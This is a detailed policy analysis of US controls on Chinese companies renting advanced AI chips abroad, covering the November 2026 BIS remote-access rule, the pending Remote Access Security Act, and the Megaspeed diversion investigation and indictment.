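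Chinese companies might not want to move in large numbers. They probably chose Southeast Asia partly to avoid American surveillance, and a company that feared a sudden cut-off would feel even less secure in Virginia than in Johor. But a company that needed tens of thousands of Blackwell chips might accept these risks if it could not get the chips anywhere else.

Some opponents of a complete ban could welcome the move, because American data centre operators would earn the rent, intelligence agencies would have stronger legal powers over the providers, and the government could stop the service more easily. These advantages would not reassure someone concerned mainly about the finished model, which is equally useful to the Chinese armed forces wherever a developer trained it.

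Both versions of the act would cover chips in the United States, but the Senate bill, unlike the House bill, would apply only when the customer gains access from outside the country. Under the Senate text, BIS apparently could not require a licence if a Chinese company's engineers logged in from an office in California.

### What would restrictions cost allies and American companies?

Cloud companies would probably bear most of the direct cost. BIS already has trouble enforcing the controls on hardware, as Tan notes, citing Government Accountability Office assessments, so it would depend on providers to investigate their own customers. Latham & Watkins advised providers to screen customers and add contract terms in case new rules interrupted the service. Cloud users also needed a plan in case they lost access while waiting for a licence.

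Providers would lose business too. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, by Tan's figures, partly to serve Chinese customers. Some smaller companies, such as Nscale, depend even more on Chinese customers. Because Blackwells are scarce, other customers might rent the chips instead, but perhaps not at the same price or for as long.

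Countries that host the data centres would lose some revenue and have to accept more American control over businesses on their territory. Tan expects the strongest objections in Southeast Asia. American companies made a related argument in September 2026 against one of the defence package's bills, which would require chips to report their location. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, told congressional leaders that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American technology was harmful. The AI developer Anthropic did not join the campaign, according to Axios.

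FDD Action, a lobbying group, considers the costs justified. It argues that physical controls alone cannot protect the American lead in AI, and wants the government to prohibit adversaries' remote access, require know-your-customer (KYC) checks and set up clear enforcement powers. It does not estimate what these measures would cost cloud companies or their customers.

The effect would depend on how BIS used the authority. Requiring a licence for every foreign customer would be extremely disruptive, because companies all over the world use American clouds for storage, video and ordinary business software. Requiring one only for Chinese customers would avoid most of this disruption, but providers would then have to identify Chinese customers that use shell companies or disguise their internet addresses. Tan suggests starting with strict checks on companies on the Entity List and their affiliates,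 and auditing renters that exceed a certain amount of computing power. Under this proposal, BIS would examine licence applications only for clusters large enough to train frontier models.

A size threshold would spare most customers. The eight-A100 server that a university in Shenzhen rented has an aggregate TPP of about 40,000, while INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta has about 83 million, roughly 2,000 times as much. BIS could set a limit anywhere between the two without restricting small academic rentals. But a developer might then rent several clusters below the limit under different names. Splitting the work this way would hamper a large training run much more than inference.

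## The November 2026 rule on remote access

While the Remote Access Security Act waited in the Senate, BIS used its existing powers to restrict large rentals. Since 19 November 2026, anyone supplying advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad has needed a licence if they know the data centre will give companies headquartered in China or another Country Group D:5 country more than 12 million TPP of computing power, about as much as 760 H100s. The rule also requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. BIS still controls the chips, not their rental, so Chinese companies can generally keep renting smaller clusters abroad and clusters of any size in the United States.

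### Who wrote the rule

BIS released the 132-page rule on 16 November, days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal over suspected chip diversion. BIS used its authority under the Export Control Reform Act to skip the usual step of publishing a proposal for comment (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then revise it.

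Officials at the Treasury and the White House's National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). BIS normally drafts chip rules itself and then asks other agencies for their views, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Chris McGuire, who had earlier criticised BIS over the headquarters test, told the Wall Street Journal that this reversal was unprecedented. He took it as proof that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule until the White House forced it to act.

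There is some support for this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was blocking action on chip exports. President Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed some restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report. But The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported shortly before the release that Commerce was completing the rule, so the department may have been slow but not wholly opposed. Its attitude still matters because BIS will decide the licence applications with wide discretion.

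### The licence requirement in section 744.24

BIS put the new end-use control in section 744.24 of the EAR. Someone needs a licence under this section if all of these conditions are met:

- The item is an advanced AI chip, a computer containing such chips, or related software or technology.
- The person is exporting or reexporting the item, or transferring it within a foreign country.
- The item is for a data centre that will give computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau.
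- That computing power exceeds 12 million TPP in total.
- The person knows all this at the time of the transaction.

The list of embargoed countries determines which customers the rule covers, wherever the data centre is. Section 744.24 matters for data centres outside those countries, and applies in Norway or Japan as much as in Malaysia. Johnson describes the rule as restricting shipments to data centres in the embargoed countries, but those shipments already needed a licence.

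The first condition covers almost everything under control numbers 3A090 and 4A090, including chips weaker than the A100. Morrison Foerster notes that it excludes high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that chip makers package alongside AI processors.

The rule also sets no minimum for American content. Normally a foreign-made product can contain a small share of controlled American parts, often up to 25% of its value, without coming under the EAR. Morrison Foerster calls the new control a "see-through" provision because a covered chip remains covered after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a larger system. A small American share of the system's value therefore does not exempt a reseller who knows about the restricted use from the licence requirement.

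"Knowledge" has its usual meaning in the EAR, which includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers and look for any direct or indirect ownership or control from a D:5 country or Macau. This inquiry is wider than the headquarters test. A Singaporean company with a Chinese minority shareholder might not count as Chinese under that test, but a provider would have to look into the shareholding to be sure.

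BIS will review licence applications for remote access case by case, whereas it applies a presumption of denial to a direct sale of B200s to a company in Beijing. The rules are therefore still more lenient towards renting these chips than buying them. BIS could approve a cluster for a customer-service chatbot and refuse the same cluster for training a frontier model, or approve a lease on condition that the operator checks what the customer is doing. But BIS says the restrictions are meant to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models, so applicants planning large training runs are unlikely to get an easy review.

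### How many chips exceed the threshold

The threshold in H100s and B200s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

A provider can therefore give a Chinese customer access to up to 757 H100s without a licence. The limit applies to the computing power available to the customer rather than the size of the data centre, so a data centre with 20,000 H100s can still host a small Chinese tenant.

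| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | About 5,000 | About 2,400 |
| H100, PCIe version | About 12,100 | About 990 |
| H100, SXM version | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 334 |
| GB300 | About 60,000 | About 200 |

If INF Tech's chips in Jakarta each perform like a B200, five of its 32 racks are enough to exceed the threshold. As chips improve, even fewer racks will be enough, and the control will apply to customers with more ordinary needs unless BIS raises the threshold. SemiAnalysis and CSIS made a similar criticism of the fixed country caps in the AI Diffusion Rule.

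A cluster just below the threshold is still useful for training. Dividing 12 million TPP by 16 gives 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. CSIS's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, implies about 10²⁵ operations. At the chips' theoretical peak, this would take:

10²⁵ ÷ (750,000 × 10¹²) ≈ 13.3 million seconds, or 154 days

Real training runs are much less efficient, so the work might take closer to a year. A training run with ten times as many operations would take more than four years even at the theoretical peak. The threshold therefore lets a patient developer train a model of GPT-4's size, but not compete at the frontier by this means alone.

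The limit applies to computing power at any one time, not to the length of the lease. At the lowest H100 price advertised in April 2026, $1.65 an hour, 757 chips would cost about $11 million a year. Most universities could not afford that, but a Chinese technology company easily could.

### Linked data centres and multiple tenants

BIS adds together the computing power that a customer can use in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities on a common network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster among neighbouring buildings.

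The definition could also affect operators that are not trying to avoid the rule. Large cloud companies routinely connect their data centres so that one can take over work from another. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to assess whether BIS might count those sites together, and whether to separate the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. The firm considers the threshold and the method of adding up computing power to be key subjects for public comments.

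It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to the combined computing power of unrelated tenants. Suppose three Chinese companies each rent 300 B200s in the same building. Each lease is below the threshold, but the three total 32.4 million TPP. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another for "companies". A cautious operator would add the leases together. BIS does not appear to have published guidance on the rule by early December.

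### A change of customer after the sale

BIS's 2025 guidance did little about operators that signed up a Chinese customer after their chips had arrived. Under section 744.24, an operator now needs its own licence before it starts providing such a customer with computing power above the threshold.

The legal basis is the definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's end use. BIS treats the decision to use the chips for a large Chinese customer as such a change, even though the chips do not move. The data centre's owner or operator, or anyone else making the transfer, must get a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies whether or not that person took part in the original purchase, so selling the servers to a new owner does not remove the restriction.

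The November 2026 rule comes close to controlling the lease itself. In May 2025, BIS had suggested that putting chips to a new use could be a transfer, but only if the use involved weapons or military intelligence. The new rule extends that reasoning to commercial work when the customer is Chinese and the cluster is large enough.

### Three example leases

Suppose a cloud company in Japan wants to buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a technology company in Beijing. Japan is not one of the five countries with the new destination requirement, so only section 744.24 matters.

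A lease of 300 H100s (about 4.7 million TPP) or 300 B200s (10.8 million) needs no licence, but a lease of 300 GB300s (about 18 million) would need one. Contracts that let a provider replace old chips with newer models could therefore cross the threshold without any change in the number of chips.

A lease of 5,000 H100s comes to about 79 million TPP, more than six times the threshold. If the company selling the servers to the Japanese operator knows about the lease, it has to get a licence before shipping them. If the seller doesn't know, because the operator finds the Beijing customer later, the operator has to get the licence. The same requirements apply to a lease of 5,000 B200s, which comes to 180 million TPP.

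In the third lease, the Beijing company rents 500 B200s, 250 in Osaka and 250 in Tokyo. Each half is 9 million TPP, and the total is 18 million. The operator needs a licence if it runs the two sites as linked data centres, but apparently not if they are truly separate. Separation would hamper training much more than inference. The case is harder if the operator keeps the sites apart but the customer's own software coordinates them over the internet.

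### The exception for recommender systems

Section 744.24 exempts commercial recommender systems because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The customer must use the computing power only for such systems, and the exemption comes with reporting requirements (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026).

The exception could greatly benefit companies like ByteDance, which runs recommender systems for users worldwide. BIS's description includes no obvious size limit, so a company might keep tens of thousands of chips abroad for this work. It could then reserve more of its chips in China for training language models, so the exception indirectly helps with training even if every customer obeys it.

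Checking whether they obey it is difficult. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required providers to distinguish training from inference. Section 744.24 mostly avoids that problem because a provider can count chips without knowing what runs on them, but the exception depends on what the chips are used for. The same B200 can rank videos and later train a chatbot, so a provider that does not look at its customers' programs would have to rely largely on what they tell it.

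### The deadline of 17 February 2027

BIS gave existing services 90 days to obtain a licence. A data centre that was providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP before the rule appeared must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Under BIS's wording, applying by then is not enough. Some chips already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day grace period, subject to conditions.

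The deadline affects nearly every large lease that journalists have uncovered. ByteDance's cluster in Norway is about seven times the threshold, and Tencent's lease from Oracle is at least 130 times the threshold. The operator must get a licence or reduce the service unless the customer uses its cluster only for recommendations. The deadline also covers data centres that subsidiaries of Chinese companies run for their parents. Hogan Lovells points out that BIS's May 2026 permission to keep using chips received without a required licence applied only until further notice.

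A data centre that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". BIS does not describe this as an order to switch off the chips, so the threat is milder than it may seem. An operator with a five-year contract and all the hardware it needs might keep its tenant and accept that it will get no more American chips. Few large cloud companies could do this, since they have to keep buying newer chips to stay competitive. A small company financed by Chinese customers might find the choice easier. The rule's effect on chips already installed therefore depends a good deal on whether the operator expects to need more Nvidia chips.

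### Licences for five more countries

BIS now also requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, or to transfer them within any of these countries. It says the five have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Exports of these chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia already required a licence.

This requirement has no computing threshold. A Malaysian company buying 300 B200s for a Chinese tenant stays below the 12 million TPP threshold in section 744.24 but still needs a licence to receive the chips. BIS can ask about the tenant and refuse the application or attach conditions on remote access. In the countries where Chinese companies have rented most, BIS can therefore control leases well below that threshold, as long as the operator needs new chips.

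An exception applies if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that companies must file monthly reports to use it. Morrison Foerster reads the rule as requiring whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips to file these reports. The exception removes only the licence requirement based on destination, so Oracle can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence but still needs one to rent 5,000 of them to Tencent.

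The table shows how the two requirements combine when an operator buys new chips for a Beijing company that wants to train a language model.

| Lease | Licence under section 744.24? | Licence because of the destination? |
|---|---|---|
| 300 B200s from a Japanese operator in Japan | No | No |
| 300 B200s from a Malaysian operator in Malaysia | No | Yes |
| 300 B200s from an American operator in Malaysia | No | No, subject to monthly reports |
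| 5,000 H100s from a Japanese operator in Japan | Yes | No |
| 5,000 H100s from a Malaysian operator in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| 5,000 H100s from an American operator in Malaysia | Yes | No, subject to monthly reports |
| 5,000 H100s from any operator in the United States | No | No |

American operators have a clear advantage for small leases in the five countries. A Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence to offer the same 300 chips, even to a local bank. Critics made a similar complaint about the AI Diffusion Rule, which they thought favoured the largest American cloud companies. Both rules can be defended on similar grounds, because BIS can inspect, fine and get information from an American company more easily than a foreign one. That is a reasonable argument about enforcement, but it is no reason to think Oracle's small Chinese customers are less dangerous than a Malaysian company's.

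The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Marco Rubio currently holds both posts. This power matters because Chinese customers can move. If Malaysia becomes too difficult, operators can build in India or the Philippines, where BIS could rely only on section 744.24 until it extended the list.

BIS also threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system. It threatened the foreign companies or people involved with Entity List designations and temporary export bans. Import restrictions are an unusual threat for a chip rule because they could affect a country's trade in goods unrelated to computing. A government like Malaysia's, which has attracted billions of dollars in data-centre investment, could lose more by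 ignoring hidden Chinese tenants than those tenants bring in as revenue.

### What BIS removed and kept from the AI Diffusion Rule

The November 2026 rule formally repealed the worldwide licence requirement and most of the other measures that BIS had announced it would drop in May 2025. The repealed measures included several licence exceptions and control number 4E091, which covered the weights of powerful closed models.

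BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Without that scope, section 744.24 would not have covered a large part of the market. BIS also kept the Advanced Compute Manufacturing licence exception, which helps companies move chips between countries while making them. The exception is more useful now that shipments to Malaysia need licences, since chip companies have a lot of packaging and testing done there.

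The November 2026 rule is stricter than the AI Diffusion Rule on Chinese customers and looser on everyone else. The AI Diffusion Rule's conditions on Chinese tenants mainly concerned training the largest models. The new rule requires a licence at a much smaller scale, regardless of purpose except for recommender systems. Most countries, however, no longer face a cap or, even on paper, a general licence requirement.

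BIS also tightened the rules for factories that make or package advanced chips for other companies. They must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips for data centres unless they can show otherwise. The rule gives them fewer ways to show this if the chip's designer or its parent company is based in a country that needs licences for AI chips. TechSpot reports that this will make it harder for Chinese designers to work with TSMC. The change supports the limits on renting, because a Chinese company that loses access to Nvidia chips abroad might otherwise design its own and have them made in Taiwan. It also affects designers in Singapore and the other four newly listed countries.

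### Rentals that the rule does not cover

A licence requirement still applies only to an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer of an item, and BIS did not declare that renting a chip is an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, reads the rule as materially narrowing the position in the advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 without entirely overturning it.

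Chips in the United States are therefore outside the rule. An American company that buys chips for a data centre in Virginia does not export them, and bringing chips from Taiwan into the United States is not a reexport, even though BIS writes of data centres "wherever located". The company can rent 5,000 B200s to a company in Beijing without a licence under section 744.24. A Chinese company that loses access to a cluster in Johor could rent one in Texas instead, if it accepts more American surveillance and the risk of a sudden ban. To close this gap, BIS would probably need the authority that the Remote Access Security Act would give it.

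A Chinese company can also rent small clusters from many unconnected providers. Ten leases of 750 H100s each, in ten countries outside the five, would provide nearly 119 million TPP, about ten times the threshold, without any single data centre exceeding it. The company could not easily combine the clusters to train one large model, but it could use them for experiments, fine-tuning and running models for customers, which take up much of an AI company's computing power. To stop this, BIS could count computing power by customer instead of by data centre, but each provider would then have to know what the customer was renting elsewhere.

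A Chinese business that only queries a finished model, such as a chatbot running in Singapore, uses someone else's chips for a fraction of a second at a time and would rarely come near the threshold. However, BIS's phrase "direct or indirect access" might cover a provider that set aside hundreds of chips to run a model for one Chinese company. The rule does not target ordinary use of American models, and the companies that run these models have their own restrictions on customers in China.

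The rule also does not stop a Chinese company from taking home a model it trained abroad. With 4E091 gone, no specific control on model weights remains, even for the largest closed models. A company that trained a model on a Malaysian cluster before the deadline can copy the weights to Beijing and keep using them after the operator cuts off its access. This makes the 90-day period valuable, since a cluster as large as Tencent's in Japan could finish a substantial training run before 17 February.

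### BIS's claims about earlier leases

Before November 2026, most lawyers treated ordinary commercial leases to Chinese companies as lawful. The rule makes claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access, and Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable. They matter because BIS can penalise past violations, and many operators signed large leases on the assumption that they were lawful.

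BIS would need to show that someone had supplied or transferred chips that needed a licence to treat such a lease as a violation. It could argue that a Chinese tenant with sole use of a cluster was the real end user, so the headquarters test had applied since November 2023. Its May 2025 statement that a change in end use or end user counts as an in-country transfer would support this argument.

BIS's definition of an end user and its 2023 statements about IaaS both suggest that leases to Chinese companies did not need a licence before the new rule. The new rule also suggests this. BIS calls section 744.24 a "new control" and an extension of existing ones, and sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, whereas the headquarters test applies to a single chip. If every lease to a Chinese company had already been a transfer under that test, a more lenient rule for large clusters would have made little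 sense.

BIS would have a better case where the operator was little more than a front, for example if a Chinese company had chosen and paid for the servers and controlled who could enter the building. Many arrangements fall between that and an ordinary cloud contract, including clusters that operators ordered only after securing a Chinese customer. To get a licence by 17 February, an operator in this middle group will probably have to describe its existing service to BIS, which may give BIS evidence about the lease's history. If it does not apply, it has to end the service or risk losing access to American chips.

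### Reactions in China, Congress and industry

China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, but did not specify them. On the same day Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights. The rule came out on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time in 2026. China had shown with its 2025 controls on rare earths that it could do serious harm in return.

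Case-by-case review gives the two governments something to negotiate over. The administration could approve more leases without changing the regulations, or refuse nearly all of them if relations got worse. This flexibility is useful to diplomats, but companies dislike it because they have to plan data centres years ahead. It also makes it hard to tell from the text of the rule how many Chinese leases will survive.

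John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). The title overstates the rule's reach. The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, though Moolenaar himself had warned in June that China was seeking access to them. The Associated Press noted that senators were also working on bills to let Congress review licences for chip sales to China, have the Commerce Department track AI chips, and make allies such as Japan and the Netherlands match American restrictions on supplies to Chinese chipmakers. None of these bills would regulate the rental of chips in American data centres.

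Companies' first task is to check their customers and contracts. Morrison Foerster says companies had expected some parts of the rule but not others, and that it will have major implications for a broad set of businesses. The firm advises cloud operators, chip designers and factories to review their supply agreements and consider raising their concerns with BIS, directly or through trade associations. An operator with linked data centres has the most reason to raise concerns before 19 January, because a small change in how BIS adds up computing power could determine whether it needs a licence. The comment period ends less than a month before existing services need their licences, so operators may have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the rule.

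## Enforcement: the Megaspeed case and the means of detecting hidden customers

BIS can enforce the November 2026 rule only if it can find out who is using the chips in a foreign data centre. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the best-known example of how difficult this is. It bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware and gave Alibaba access to chips in Malaysia. Such access was generally legal at the time, but US prosecutors now allege that a Chinese executive diverted Nvidia servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and is not a defendant in the case.

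### Megaspeed's owners, purchases and Chinese customer

Megaspeed began as a spin-off of a Chinese gaming company and registered in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International. According to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026), the company took its present name in March 2023, when ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. Huang Le is another name for Alice Huang, the businesswoman who ran Megaspeed. In November 2023, a new company, Swiftdata, became the sole owner. The headquarters test took effect that same month, though the timing alone doesn't show that the two events were connected.

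Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, is the only listed director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata. When reporters visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, they found an interior design firm. These records do not make clear who ultimately controls Megaspeed, so it is also unclear whether sellers needed a licence to supply it under the headquarters test.

Liang cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. Bloomberg called Megaspeed the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) gives a figure of at least $4.8 billion for June 2024 to February 2026, based on trade records. At the price Indosat paid for its Blackwell servers in Jakarta, about $43,000 per chip, $4.6 billion would buy about 106,000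 chips, although Megaspeed probably bought a mix of models.

Alibaba used Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Megaspeed, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, which cites documents that Bloomberg reviewed. Alibaba dealt with Megaspeed through a Singaporean shell company, which it ultimately owned via a Cayman Islands company. Liang adds that an Alibaba company in Singapore, Apex Enterprise Solutions, had a financial arrangement with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix.

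Customer financing can make a lease's legal position less certain, because BIS has a stronger case if the Chinese customer paid for the servers and controlled them. But an operator may borrow from a customer and still run its own data centre. Public accounts of Apex's arrangement do not give enough detail to tell which description fits better.

### The investigation and the reported limits on it

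The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement that the Department of Justice (2026) published on 17 November. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

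The trade records behind the $4.8 billion figure continue for eight months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Megaspeed could still have received hardware in that period, because server makers and resellers also sell Nvidia chips. The records do not by themselves show that anyone broke the law.

According to YAC News, Commerce investigators were told in 2025 to clear all contact with Nvidia through Jeffrey Kessler, the political appointee who heads BIS. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had called Kessler some weeks earlier. In August Teter emailed the investigators to say that Kessler had allowed Nvidia to contact them. The investigators were also ordered not to name Megaspeed in communications outside the department. The Justice Department later asked BIS to pause its work and took over the investigation.

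As YAC News points out, this sequence does not prove that the call led to the instruction or that the instruction changed any decision. A Commerce official said Kessler had told the agents to handle the case by the book. Nvidia said Teter had contacted the department to provide information and help stop illegal shipments. Even so, agents who need a political appointee's approval to speak to the main supplier will probably work more slowly, and they cannot easily warn other sellers if they cannot name the suspect.

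### The Entity List addition

BIS filed a rule on 23 November 2026 adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. The rule cites a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). BIS did not say that diversion had taken place. Anyone supplying the seven companies with items subject to the EAR now needs a licence, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

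Five of the others belong to Megaspeed's corporate group: its parent Swiftdata and the subsidiaries Speedmatrix, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International and Megaspeed (Thailand). The sixth is Apex, which belongs to Alibaba. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues. Megaspeed had already denied wrongdoing (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026) and hired an American law firm to review its compliance.

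The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four departments had wanted it for months but that "commerce has the pen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, the chip firm*). Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican from Nebraska, asked the Commerce Department to explain the delay. Megaspeed had known of the investigation since at least June 2025, when agents interviewed its chief executive. Investigators sometimes postpone a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but that does not explain this delay well.

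By November, press reports about a personal relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made the case politically urgent. They also raised questions about how carefully Nvidia had vetted one of its largest customers in the region. In December, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no evidence that Jensen Huang had broken the law.

### The December 2026 indictment

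On 8 December federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment charging three men with conspiring to divert servers to China, "Including on Behalf of Megaspeed and its Customers", according to the Department of Justice's announcement, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment* (2026). Prosecutors had already charged two of them, Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang, in March, and have now added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive. Liaw and Chang used to work for an American server maker, which the Associated Press identified as Super Micro.

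Prosecutors allege that Shao financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers, coordinated the servers' shipment to China and used his own companies to hide the real buyers. They say the customers included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military, and that one of Shao's companies develops parts for missile and radar systems, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026).

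The server maker had stopped Megaspeed's orders around late February 2025 for compliance reasons. A broker, Ting-Wei Sun, allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the server maker's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and wrote in a text message that Megaspeed was the real buyer. At eight chips per server, that would be more than 8,000 chips.

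The March charges concern a wider alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors say the men used a pass-through company and kept non-working "dummy" servers to show inspectors after the real ones had left. *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026) connects the $2.5 billion with Shao, but the figure covers the whole alleged scheme and is not the value of Megaspeed's diverted chips.

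Sun pleaded guilty in October to conspiring to violate export controls, which gives the prosecutors' account some support. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Shao and Chang are fugitives. Jensen Huang told lawmakers in early December that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, describes the indictment as containing the administration's most definitive allegation so far that Megaspeed facilitated smuggling. Prosecutors have yet to prove that allegation at trial.

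Separately from these charges, Gooding's *Jensen Huang Faces Two New Bombshells as Nvidia Scrutiny Grows* summarises a New York Times report that Megaspeed executives had kept in contact with China's main spy agency. Such contact would be a reason to investigate the company, but it would not show where its chips went.

### How lawful leasing can hide diversion

A cloud company has a legitimate reason to buy thousands of servers, which makes it good cover for smuggling. Suppose an operator in Malaysia orders 1,000 servers, each with eight H100s. It installs 700 and rents them to a technology company in Beijing, then secretly ships the other 300 to China. Before November 2026, the lease generally needed no licence, but the shipment to China was illegal. The operator could use the same purchase order and declared destination for all 1,000 servers.

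The lawful tenant helps conceal the shipment, because its demand explains the size of the order. A seller that learns of the tenant may stop asking questions. Secrecy is also a poor guide to which companies are smuggling. Alibaba kept its distance from Megaspeed, and the engineers who flew hard drives to Malaysia worked through local companies, even though renting was generally lawful in both cases.

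Under the new rule the lease in this example needs a licence too, because the 5,600 rented H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 89 million, more than seven times the threshold. Investigators would look for different evidence of each violation. The shipment leaves empty racks and perhaps customs records, while the lease leaves contracts, payments and network traffic. The table compares how well the main enforcement methods work against each.

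| Method | Can it reveal chips moved to China? | Can it reveal a hidden Chinese tenant? | Who does most of the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership checks | Sometimes, if the buyer is a front | Yes, if the checker can trace the owner | Sellers and operators |
| Audits and operators' reports | Yes, if auditors identify each chip | Yes, from contracts and payments | Operators |
| BIS inspections | Yes, if inspectors test the machines | Only with access to records | BIS and host governments |
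| BIS review of offshore access | It identifies countries to investigate | It identifies countries to investigate | BIS |
| Entity Listing | No, it follows an investigation | No, it follows an investigation | BIS, then suppliers |
| Penalties on countries | Indirectly | Indirectly | Host governments |
| Whistleblower rewards | Yes | Yes | Insiders and BIS |
| Location verification | Yes | No | Chip makers and operators |

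### Ownership checks

Two suppliers seem to have reached opposite conclusions about Megaspeed. The server maker put its orders on hold. Nvidia had no serious concerns about Megaspeed's lack of revenue or a clear ownership structure when it reviewed the company as a prospective customer. Teter said this in testimony that a House committee released in December, according to Reuters' *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026). In its May 2025 guidance, BIS tells sellers to check who owns a new customer and whether an order fits the customer's business.

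Sellers pay for these checks and lose money when a customer fails them, so they have little incentive to be thorough. The server maker's case is different because its check worked, but prosecutors say an insider got around it by using another buyer. An ownership check on that buyer, a Japanese company, would have shown only that it was Japanese. To discover the arrangement, the seller would have had to ask which data centre would use the servers and confirm the answer with that data centre.

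Operators are better placed to check tenants, since they negotiate the contracts and receive the payments. They can refuse to sign until, for example, a Singaporean shell company proves who owns its Cayman Islands parent. But a dishonest operator may already know who the owner is and help to hide it, so ownership checks are most useful when an independent auditor or BIS can test them.

### Audits and reports by operators

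An auditor can compare an operator's purchases with the chips in its data centre, and its list of customers with its bank records. Electricity use offers another check. At about 1,400 watts per H100 with cooling, 5,000 busy chips should use:

5,000 × 1,400 = 7,000,000 watts, or 7 megawatts

If the data centre uses only two megawatts, either most of the chips are idle or some are elsewhere. Power use can also help auditors check leases. If a small local company supposedly rents a cluster that runs at full power day and night, the auditor should ask what the company does with it and where the money comes from.

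Megaspeed said in November that its law firm would count all the company's graphics processors and independently verify its export compliance. The review could produce useful evidence, but Megaspeed chose the firm and pays it. BIS could get more reliable results by approving auditors itself and requiring operators to give them serial numbers, contracts and payment records. Operators would pay for the audits, and the expense would burden small companies most.

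The November 2026 rule requires suppliers to file monthly reports when they use the exception for American companies in the five newly controlled countries. BIS can use these reports to see where chips are supposed to be, but they are less useful against someone willing to lie unless BIS compares them with other records or visits the site.

### BIS inspections and staffing

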